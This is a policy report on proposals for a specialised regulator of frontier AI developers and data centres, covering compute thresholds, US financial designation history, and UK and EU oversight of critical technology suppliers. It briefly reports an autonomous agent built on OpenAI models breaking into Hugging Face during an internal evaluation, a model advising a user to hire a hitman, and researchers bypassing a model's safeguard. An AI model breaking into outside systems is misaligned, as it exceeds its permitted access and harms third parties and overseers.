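# Proposals for a Specialised Regulator of Systemically Important AI Systems and Computing Infrastructure

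## What is being proposed, and why?

A specialised regulator of advanced AI would have staff who know the technology well enough to check a developer's claims, a standing legal right to examine the most important AI systems and the data centres that run them, and legal power to act on what the staff find. Most proposals make it a government agency, and some make it an industry body under government supervision. As of December 2026, several jurisdictions have parts of such a regulator, but none appears to have combined them. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, members of Congress have drafted three bills that would each create such a regulator.

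Existing institutions do some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test new models before release, sometimes jointly (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). But these evaluators only report their findings, and somebody else decides whether to release the model. To close that gap, the campaign group ControlAI proposes turning such institutes into independent national regulators that license developers. Standards bodies write rules but don't enforce them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes a voluntary risk management framework for AI. A court can compel a company to pay or to stop, but only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) lists American lawsuits that include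 wrongful-death claims against chatbot companies over the suicides of young people.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Claude Fable 5, which the American developer Anthropic launched in June 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have capabilities severe enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the safeguards the paper proposes apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The definition excludes narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as a drug-discovery program that produced over 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules.

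Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication. Lawmakers have used compute as a rough stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would cross the EU threshold in about twelve days and the US one in just under four months.

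Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. An example is engineers using an unreleased model to write the company's own software.

Supervision is ongoing oversight of named firms, in which the supervisor has broad rights to information and discretion over when to act. Bank supervisors, for example, can read a bank's internal risk assessments and ask for changes to a product before it reaches customers. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers with funding from the securities industry.

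### The problems behind the proposals

Governments mostly know only what developers choose to tell them about frontier models. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, explains why these models are harder to inspect than other technologies. A regulator with doubts about a car or a medical device can buy one, take it apart and test it against published science. But trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover the methods behind a frontier model, and academic researchers cannot rebuild the largest ones in their own laboratories. Examining the finished software would not show how it works either, because a learning algorithm wrote it and people cannot yet read it. Hadfield cites a model that researchers trained on examples of insecure computer code. It produced more insecure code, and it also advised a user unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

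Developers' knowledge of their own models is limited too. Users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at hard problems, and years after the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, one user discovered a nonsense string that made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that no one can test a general-purpose model exhaustively. A regulator that only copied the developer's files would therefore have the same gaps in its knowledge, which is one reason the proposals include expert staff and continuing access as well as disclosure.

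Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed a modest remedy, a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced AI systems to report their safety-test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimated the burden at roughly five companies sending one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

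Serious harm may also come before a model is released, when a regulator whose powers start at the point of sale could not yet examine it. In 2023 the argument for this rested largely on how companies work. Thieves can take a model before launch, staff and contract testers use it for months, and a developer may keep some models in-house permanently to produce inventions it then sells. Then, in July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation with an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

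Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It may therefore not cover the breach that prompted it.

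A model's release can be hard to undo. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that make up the trained system) only to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several public websites. Running a trained model costs far less than creating one, which means many more people can misuse a model than could have built it.

The third problem is dependence on a few firms. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary placed Claude Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, under export controls days after launch, because researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but this one decision forced it to disable both models overnight for every customer worldwide, and it restored access only two weeks later, as the South African news site TechCentral reported. A software flaw could spread the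 same way if many services ran on the same model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which takes its title from the branch of financial oversight that watches the banking system as a whole, addresses such risks, which build up across several AI firms at once and which no single firm's safety team would see.

The evidence for this problem is weaker than for the other two. The Fable 5 episode shows that customers can lose access quickly, but not how much damage followed, and customers with a contract at a second developer could have switched. The episode also supports the opposite worry, because a government order cut off the service. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned afterwards that officials could use the same kind of order against any company that became inconvenient. Supporters of a regulator answer that published procedures would be better than improvisation,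 though these would not by themselves remove the government's existing power to issue such orders.

### From licences for models to oversight of companies

Two proposals from July 2023 contain most of the ideas in later ones. In one, Anderljung and colleagues, 24 researchers whose affiliations included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities, set out three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. They described two main ways to secure compliance. A supervisory authority could punish developers who broke the standards with fines or, in bad cases, exclusion from the market. A licensing system would require developers to get permission before deploying a model widely, and perhaps before developing it. Requiring permission at the development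 stage has precedents. In the United States, builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The group thought licences were excessive for the models of 2023 and reserved them for activities where there was evidence of large-scale risk and other approaches looked inadequate.

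In the same month, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a smaller measure, a national registry of AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much compute and what data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to pass any test. The government would enforce registration by penalising businesses that bought access to unregistered models, much as employers are penalised for failing to check workers' papers. It could then quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield says the registry could grow into a full regulatory agency.

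By 2025 attention had shifted from regulating models to regulating the companies that develop them. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) argued that governments should treat AI developers somewhat as they treat banks. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepted supervision. At first supervisors would mostly collect information and share good safety practices among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a launch, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The advantage is that the government can learn before it commits to detailed rules. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argued that the law should cover large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses.

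In June and July 2026, an academic discussion became a political one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body like FINRA. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies mainly on internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Trump calling this approach "self-policing". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts between a laboratory and an outside supervisor, but acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a laboratory ordered to stop years of work could withdraw or move the work abroad. It therefore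 argues that lasting oversight needs a statute.

The three congressional bills are attempts at such a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. The other two rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A more sweeping plan from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain federal charters, as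 national banks do, and bar them from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. The plan is a framework and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Democrats, who sponsor most of these bills, won both houses of Congress in November 2026. But Trump still opposes anything that might slow the industry, so none of the bills is close to becoming law.

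### Would existing law be enough?

The main opposing view is that AI needs no regulator of its own. Medical regulators can deal with AI in medical devices and bank supervisors with AI in lending, while courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Winter and Bullock, who describe this view fairly but disagree with it, associate it with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, who wants government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. History gives the argument some support. Heavy regulation arguably kept nuclear power, a clean source of energy, too expensive to build, which led to many deaths from air pollution. In 1992 Congress tried to get ahead of home audio taping with a dedicated statute, but the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. The view has also had support in the White House, whose senior AI adviser until June 2026, Sriram Krishnan,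 told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a middle position. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would avoid a large agency but give up part of the liability law that the simpler opposing view depends on.

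Proponents of a regulator argue that sector rules work by controlling identifiable users, such as hospitals, banks and airlines, but a general-purpose model that can help design a weapon or attack a computer network is dangerous in the hands of people no sector regulator oversees, especially criminals. Hadfield compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the safety of the appliances that use it. On liability, Wills argues that lawsuits are a poor tool for society-wide risks because damages are awarded only after the harm and are limited by what the company can pay. Liability can also complement regulation, as in the SAFE draft, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

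This reply is persuasive on the gap in coverage but does less to answer the historical objection that governments regulate new technologies badly. Winter and Bullock partly accept that objection. They oppose strict licensing for now and want governments to build expertise and reporting systems first. They argue that recruiting scarce specialists and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act late and clumsily. Wills warns that under his own proposal, supervisors may defer too much to firms that pay far better than the state, may use their discretion arbitrarily, and will hold secrets that attract hackers. *Who Can Say No?* adds that a supervisor would depend on the laboratory for access and the expertise to understand what it sees.

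Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could actually succeed. Wills believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. A supporter of existing law would dispute the first, and the Hugging Face breach illustrates the disagreement. Laws against computer intrusion already cover such an attack once it has happened, but they give officials no reason to be inside the developer's test environment beforehand. The two sides disagree about whether officials should be there at all.

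## Which AI firms, models and data centres would count as systemically important?

Proposals call a firm or model "systemically important" for two different reasons, which they often fail to distinguish. The first is that other organisations depend on it and would be disrupted if the provider failed. A company whose software schedules surgery at four hundred hospitals is important in this sense, even if the software itself is harmless. The second is that the system could cause harm while it is working. A model that gives competent help with a biological weapon is dangerous even if it has only twenty users and nobody else would notice if it disappeared.

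Some systems are both dangerous and essential to their users. When officials restricted Fable 5 as dangerous, its customers lost a service they relied on. The distinction matters because dependence and danger need different remedies. A hospital that relies on one supplier needs a backup and time to switch, while a dangerous model needs testing, secure storage and perhaps limits on who can use it.

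### How American finance designates firms

Designation is a formal decision that places a named firm or service under special oversight. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave this power to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a financial company that is not a bank if two-thirds of its ten voting members agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. The law lists eleven factors for the Council to weigh, including the company's debts, its links to other large firms and its importance as a lender. The eleventh is anything else the Council considers relevant. Once a company is designated, the Federal Reserve supervises it.

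The statute contains a rough version of both tests. The Council can act if either a company's financial distress or the scale, concentration or mix of its activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), only four companies have ever received this designation: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. The Council designated them in 2013 and 2014, and by October 2018 none was still designated. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal court found its designation arbitrary and capricious. The Council rescinded the other three designations itself. By the time of its release, GE Capital had shed $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent. Prudential, by contrast, had grown, and the Council redacted much of the report that explained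 why the company no longer posed a threat. There is no public record of the Council starting the process for any other firm since 2014.

The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons why the designation power may have become politically untenable. The government designated only four firms, so they could credibly complain that it had singled them out and left their competitors alone. The process was slow, with more than a year between the final rule and the first designation. Three of the four firms were insurers, which the states regulate, so the industry could present designation as a federal takeover. The Federal Reserve also never finished the special rules for designated firms, because it struggled to adapt requirements written for banks to a different business. However, Steven Mnuchin, Treasury Secretary in the first Trump administration, said in 2019 that designation had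 encouraged the companies to reduce their risks. GE Capital's record supports that claim, but Prudential's does not.

Under its other designation power, the Council designated eight "financial market utilities" in 2012, and all eight still have that status. These are the systems through which banks and traders settle payments and trades. One of them, the Depository Trust Company, is the central depository for American securities. They are systemically important almost entirely because other firms depend on them. Designation placed lighter requirements on them than on the insurers. They had to improve their risk management, mostly under the regulator they already had, and in return they gained access to accounts and emergency lending at the Federal Reserve.

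In March 2026 the U.S. Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed to make designating a company harder. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the Council would first look for risky activities across the market and consider an individual company only if regulators could not deal with the risk that way. It would have to find that the benefits justified the costs, and estimate how likely the company was to get into serious trouble. Before any in-depth review, it would tell the company or its regulators what to fix and expect results within 180 days. Most of this comes from 2019 guidance that the Council abandoned in 2023. The Council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting. The September agenda in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists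 no vote on it.

### Lessons for an AI designation power

A power that requires a vote to designate a named company may go unused. The largest banking groups, by contrast, come under tougher rules automatically because of their size, and they remain under them. The comparison is imperfect because banks already had federal supervisors and insurers did not. But AI developers, like insurers, have no federal supervisor of their own, and they are likely to fight designation as the insurers did.

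The complaint about being singled out would be weaker in AI if the government designated all frontier developers at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten, few enough to cover in one decision. Designating only one or two would invite the same complaint, and probably a lawsuit.

Likelihoods would be harder to estimate for AI than for insurance. A regulator can study past failures to judge how likely an insurer is to collapse, but there is no comparable record for models that might help someone build a weapon. The Council's proposal allows it to consider risks without historical precedent, and an AI regulator would need at least that much freedom under its statute. Otherwise a company could defeat a designation by pointing out that the feared event had never happened.

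The Council prefers to look at activities first, and many people would similarly rather regulate particular uses of AI than the companies behind the models. Experience in financial regulation gives some reason for caution about this approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators have adopted almost no activity-based rules on systemic risk since the Council began to favour them in 2019. Companies did not get much new oversight in that period either.

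### The cybersecurity category

One official American category does rest on dependence and could include technology companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, uses the term "systemically important entities" for infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant, cascading harm (CISA, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*). An earlier bill, the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act*, would have written a similar designation power into law. CISA instead began drawing up its list under the presidential memorandum and was still identifying organisations in November 2024 (Smith, 2024, *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*).

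No public list appears to have followed, and CISA may lack the people to complete one. In congressional testimony in April 2026, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) said the agency was operating at less than half its capacity. Even a complete list might change little by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a system of voluntary partnerships across 16 sectors, where much depends on whether private owners cooperate.

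### Tests based on models

Most AI proposals start with a compute threshold rather than a vote or a measure of dependence. Legal duties begin at a set amount of training compute, so nobody has to decide that a particular model is dangerous. Developers of models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an industry body that would include any entity maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold.

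California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold but adds a condition that the company had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same test, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. A pending Michigan bill would cover cheaper models, those costing more than $5 million in compute, if the developer had spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the past year. CSIS suspects that the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million.

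The choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ greatly affects how many models are covered. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the higher threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between the two thresholds. The industry body that Thomas proposes is meant to bind every frontier developer, but on those figures it would have had only two members, xAI and OpenAI, and would have left out Google and Anthropic. Epoch's figures are outside estimates made before Fable 5 came out, so the true number of members could be higher.

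Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using any property of a model to decide whom the law covers. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It improved on earlier models through a new kind of training and by doing more computation on each question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A training threshold doesn't count the computation a model does when someone uses it. Lawmakers would also have to define training compute, including whether failed runs count, and developers could arrange their work to stay just under the threshold.

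A threshold based directly on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under regulation. This would be particularly damaging while outsiders rely on developers' own tests.

### Tests based on companies

Some risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together on one task, each well below any threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose that the law cover companies. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies' budgets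 change more slowly than their technology. Legislators without technical training could also understand it more easily.

If a developer split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid a spending test, this would be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier, and banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may become cheap, in which case a spending test would miss the small developers who had them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the biggest developers would still need separate oversight.

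Anthropic (2026) combines the two approaches in its proposed regulatory framework. It would cover a developer only if training one of its models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and the company also passed one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual research and development budget for AI above $1 billion. This would exempt rich companies that train only small models, as well as startups with large models until their revenue or research spending passes the threshold. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may take less compute to train in future and that a capability threshold may then make sense.

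Case-by-case designation can fill some of the gaps. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, which brings the same duties as exceeding that threshold. Thomas would allow designation only for newcomers that have plainly structured themselves to evade the rules, so it would not cover a small developer that had innocently produced a dangerous model.

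### Four invented cases

Four invented entities show how the tests work in practice.

The frontier developer trained its largest model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, earns $6 billion a year from AI and spends $4 billion on research. The cloud company rents data-centre capacity to AI developers, hospitals and banks, and trains no models. The open-weight developer has forty staff and an annual budget of $60 million. It trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. Outside testers then found that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks. The model service sells an AI assistant to 400 hospitals and 60 banks. It earns $700 million a year and spends $100 million on research, but it rents the frontier developer's model and has given it only a little extra training.

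| Test | Frontier developer | Cloud company | Open-weight developer | Model service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU threshold: model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Thomas: model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Anthropic: above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus revenue or research spending | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed (enough revenue, too little compute) |
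| EU designation of a particular model | Already caught | Missed | Could catch | Missed |
| Thomas: designation of evaders | Already caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| CISA category: cascading national harm from disruption | Possibly | Probably | Missed | Possibly |
| Oversight Council: non-bank financial companies | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The four numerical tests all give the same result here, even though the proposals behind them differ on principle. They give different results only for companies near a threshold. If the frontier developer had stopped at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the test in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* would not cover it, but the other three would. If it had kept its $4 billion budget but built only small models, each below 10²⁵ FLOP, only the spending test would cover it.

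Changing the thresholds in these four tests would not bring in the cloud company, because none of them measures how much others depend on a firm. Legislators have other ways to cover it. SB 1047 would have placed duties directly on the operators of large computing clusters. UK and EU financial authorities can designate cloud providers that many banks rely on, and a proposal for "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" would extend that idea. Size alone is a poor guide to the importance of an individual data centre. A regulator might want to inspect a site where one developer trains a frontier model, because of what the site may produce. It might also want to require a backup for a smaller site that holds hospital records, because hospitals would lose those records if the site failed.

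Whether the model service is systemically important depends less on how many customers it has than on how easily they could leave. The Oversight Council's proposed guidance describes concentration as a source of risk. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the concern is whether customers could replace a service in time, at a similar price and volume, if its providers withdrew. The service would hardly be systemically important if the 400 hospitals could switch to another assistant overnight, but it might well be if each needed nine months to approve a replacement. The same inquiry would show that the service relies on the frontier developer, so a single failure could disable both.

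When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The open-weight developer illustrates this concern. Only the EU's power to designate individual models could cover the developer, and designation might come too late. The AI Office could impose duties on the developer but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

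### Who should update the test?

All these numbers will become outdated, so somebody must have the power to change them. California's legislators considered, then dropped, a provision in SB 53 that would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if he found that smaller developers might pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature would then have had to pass a new law to cover them. CSIS describes this as much slower than designation by the European AI Office, though more democratic. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, with outside advice and legal limits on its discretion. Thomas gives the job to the government supervisor and allows the industry body only to advise.

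His reason is that membership determines both who pays to comply and who votes on the rules, so established developers would want to draw the boundary to suit themselves. They could favour a low threshold, which would load startups with costs that a large company would barely notice, or a high one, which would leave a few large companies to write the rules alone. Anthropic's proposal does not fit the low-threshold pattern, since Anthropic would almost certainly meet its own test while many smaller rivals would not. But Anthropic is still one of the companies concerned, so a regulator would need its own evidence for the figures.

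Experience in finance shows that companies will work hard to avoid being designated as systemically important. When the Oversight Council considered designating asset managers, the industry stopped the effort early, reportedly with help from the Securities and Exchange Commission. In March 2026, *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework*, from the investment funds' trade association ICI, called the proposal for a higher threshold for designation "a welcome and much needed step".

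Politics can still affect the decision when it is made inside government. The Council loosened its guidance in 2019 and tightened it in 2023 as the presidency changed hands, and it proposed another reversal in 2026. A 2019 rule requires it to seek public comment before each change, which has slowed the reversals but not prevented them. An AI regulator would be no better protected from politics because, as Thomas points out, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

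The Council's record therefore supports writing a simple company-level spending threshold into the statute, so that the largest developers come under oversight without a vote. The regulator could adjust the figure within limits set by Congress, after publishing its reasons. It would still need the power to designate companies that a spending threshold would miss, such as a small developer with a dangerous model or a cloud company that thousands of hospitals rely on. It would need separate criteria and duties for each kind of case before making its first designation. Officials would also have to be willing to designate a company that could take them to court, which the Council has not done since 2014.

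## How are critical technology suppliers overseen, and what if one fails?

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already oversee some cloud companies, because so many banks depend on them. The term in British law for such a supplier is "critical third party". In October 2025, a failure in automated systems at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, caused an outage at two British banks, Lloyds and Halifax, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks*. The banks depended on Amazon Web Services to repair the fault, but their regulators had not yet begun to oversee the company.

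### How Britain designates a supplier

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, allows the Treasury to designate a company that supplies services to regulated financial firms, but only if it concludes that a failure or disruption of those services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much essential activities rely on the services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. It must also consult the three financial regulators, give the company written notice and consider its reply. The regulators usually recommend whom to designate, but the Treasury can act without a recommendation. The test considers only dependence on the supplier, not whether its product is dangerous.

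The Treasury did not use this power for almost three years. The regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had made no progress on designating any major cloud or AI provider, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) lists them as Microsoft's Irish operating company, Oracle's British subsidiary, and the Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud companies for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

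The Treasury designated particular legal entities within much larger groups. It did not designate Amazon's parent company in Seattle, for instance. The regulators can still demand documents from other companies in the same group. All four designated companies responded with supportive public statements, whereas the insurer MetLife sued over its American designation. One likely reason is that British designation is less burdensome. It imposes no capital requirements, and most of the duties apply only to services whose failure could threaten the financial system.

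### What a designated company must do

Three regulators share oversight of critical technology suppliers. The Bank of England monitors the stability of the whole financial system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Each must consult the other two before using its powers over a critical third party.

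The rulebook of the Bank of England (2024) begins with six fundamental rules for designated companies: act with integrity; use due skill, care and diligence; behave prudently; manage risks effectively; organise their affairs responsibly; and be open and cooperative with the regulators. The first five rules apply only to "systemic" services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system, while the sixth applies to everything the company provides to financial firms.

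Within three months of designation, the company must send the regulators an assessment of its own compliance, and another every year after that. Within twelve months, it must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service and write a plan for handling incidents. It must rehearse that plan with a representative sample of its financial customers in the first year and at least every two years afterwards.

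The company must also run scenario tests. It sets a limit on how much disruption to each systemic service would be tolerable, then tests whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. Suppose a cloud company sets a limit of four hours for a service that banks use to process payments. It might test what would happen if a fire closed its main data centre on the last working day of the month. If recovery took nine hours, the company would have to tell the banks, because it must share test results with the firms that use the service. The company chooses its own limit, which is a weakness, but a regulator could order it to choose a stricter one.

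After a serious incident, the supplier must report to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable, again whenever the situation changes significantly, and once more after solving the problem. The final report covers the root causes and the likelihood of a recurrence. The rules set no deadline in hours for the first report.

Regulators who want an independent opinion can require a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the company pays. When the company appoints the expert, the contract must waive confidentiality towards the regulators and let them see source data, working papers and any drafts the company has received. This would make it hard for a company to get a critical report softened without the regulators noticing.

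The regulators can order a designated company to do or stop doing something. If the company breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly, or restrict or ban its business with financial firms. The Act's chapter on critical third parties gives them no power to impose fines. They can use a ban only if it would not itself threaten financial stability. The Treasury designated Amazon because British banks rely so heavily on its cloud, so the regulators could hardly cut them all off from it. They are more likely to attach conditions or forbid new contracts.

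### Where AI developers fit

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* reports that more than 75 percent of British financial firms were using AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI models, but the Treasury designated them because they are the largest suppliers of cloud services to British finance. It has not designated any company for developing AI.

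The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July designations and said "there may come a time" when the government should consider particular AI firms. Her comment was milder than the January recommendation. The Treasury told the committee that it expected to designate only a small number of suppliers.

The existing law would allow the Treasury to designate an AI developer if enough financial firms came to depend on it, and several of the rules would suit AI developers. "Disruption" includes a service that is running but not performing as intended, so it could cover a case where a developer replaced the model behind a bank's fraud checks and the new version missed more fraud. A designated developer would also have to assess and test such a change before making it. Even without designation, the regulators might obtain some information about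 a developer. A designated cloud company must take reasonable steps to ensure that its essential subcontractors give the regulators relevant information, and those subcontractors could include a developer whose model banks use through the cloud company.

But the regime covers only services to finance. The model service in the earlier example, with 400 hospitals and 60 banks as customers, would have duties only for what it sold to the banks. The rules also deal mainly with keeping services running, and a model that runs without interruption could still help someone attack a computer network.

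### The European version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is based on the same idea. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, and there were still 19 when Britain made its designations, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. The European list includes the same four cloud groups, along with the data-centre operator Equinix, the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom and the financial data company Bloomberg. It includes no company whose main business is developing AI models.

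Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer. Under DORA, the lead overseer can demand documents, interview staff and inspect offices and data centres. To inspect a site outside the EU, it needs the supplier's consent and must notify the host country's authorities, who can object. After its investigations, the lead overseer can issue recommendations on matters such as security or subcontracting.

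These recommendations are not binding. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can require banks to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts.

DORA's fines are for obstruction. If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the EU's lead overseers can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for at most six months, which adds up to about half a percent of one year's turnover. They cannot fine a supplier that cooperates fully and then rejects a recommendation. British regulators have no power to fine suppliers, but they can give them binding orders, whereas the lead overseers cannot order a supplier to change how it runs its services.

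### What if a supplier runs out of money?

Both regimes are designed mainly for companies that are still in business. The British rules require a supplier to tell the regulators immediately if it is in financial difficulty and considering insolvency proceedings. It must also have arrangements for transferring a service to another provider and returning customers' data. But the rules do not let a regulator take over an insolvent cloud company, and they provide no fund to pay the company's staff while customers move elsewhere.

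In the United States, members of Congress have asked whether the AI industry's borrowing could cause such failures. Twenty-two House Democrats wrote to the Financial Stability Oversight Council in November 2025, asking it to study what a rapid fall in the value of AI companies and data centres would do to the financial system (Office of Rep. Foster, 2025). The Council set up an AI working group in December to explore AI's benefits for finance and monitor its risks.

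In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in January, four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked the group to go further by opening a formal investigation into AI debt and compelling banks, insurers and private lenders to hand over data. They cited estimates that AI and technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion on data centres by 2028 and cover less than half of it with their own cash. They thought the first companies to fail might be those that only rent out data-centre capacity, such as CoreWeave, which had borrowed more than $14 billion.

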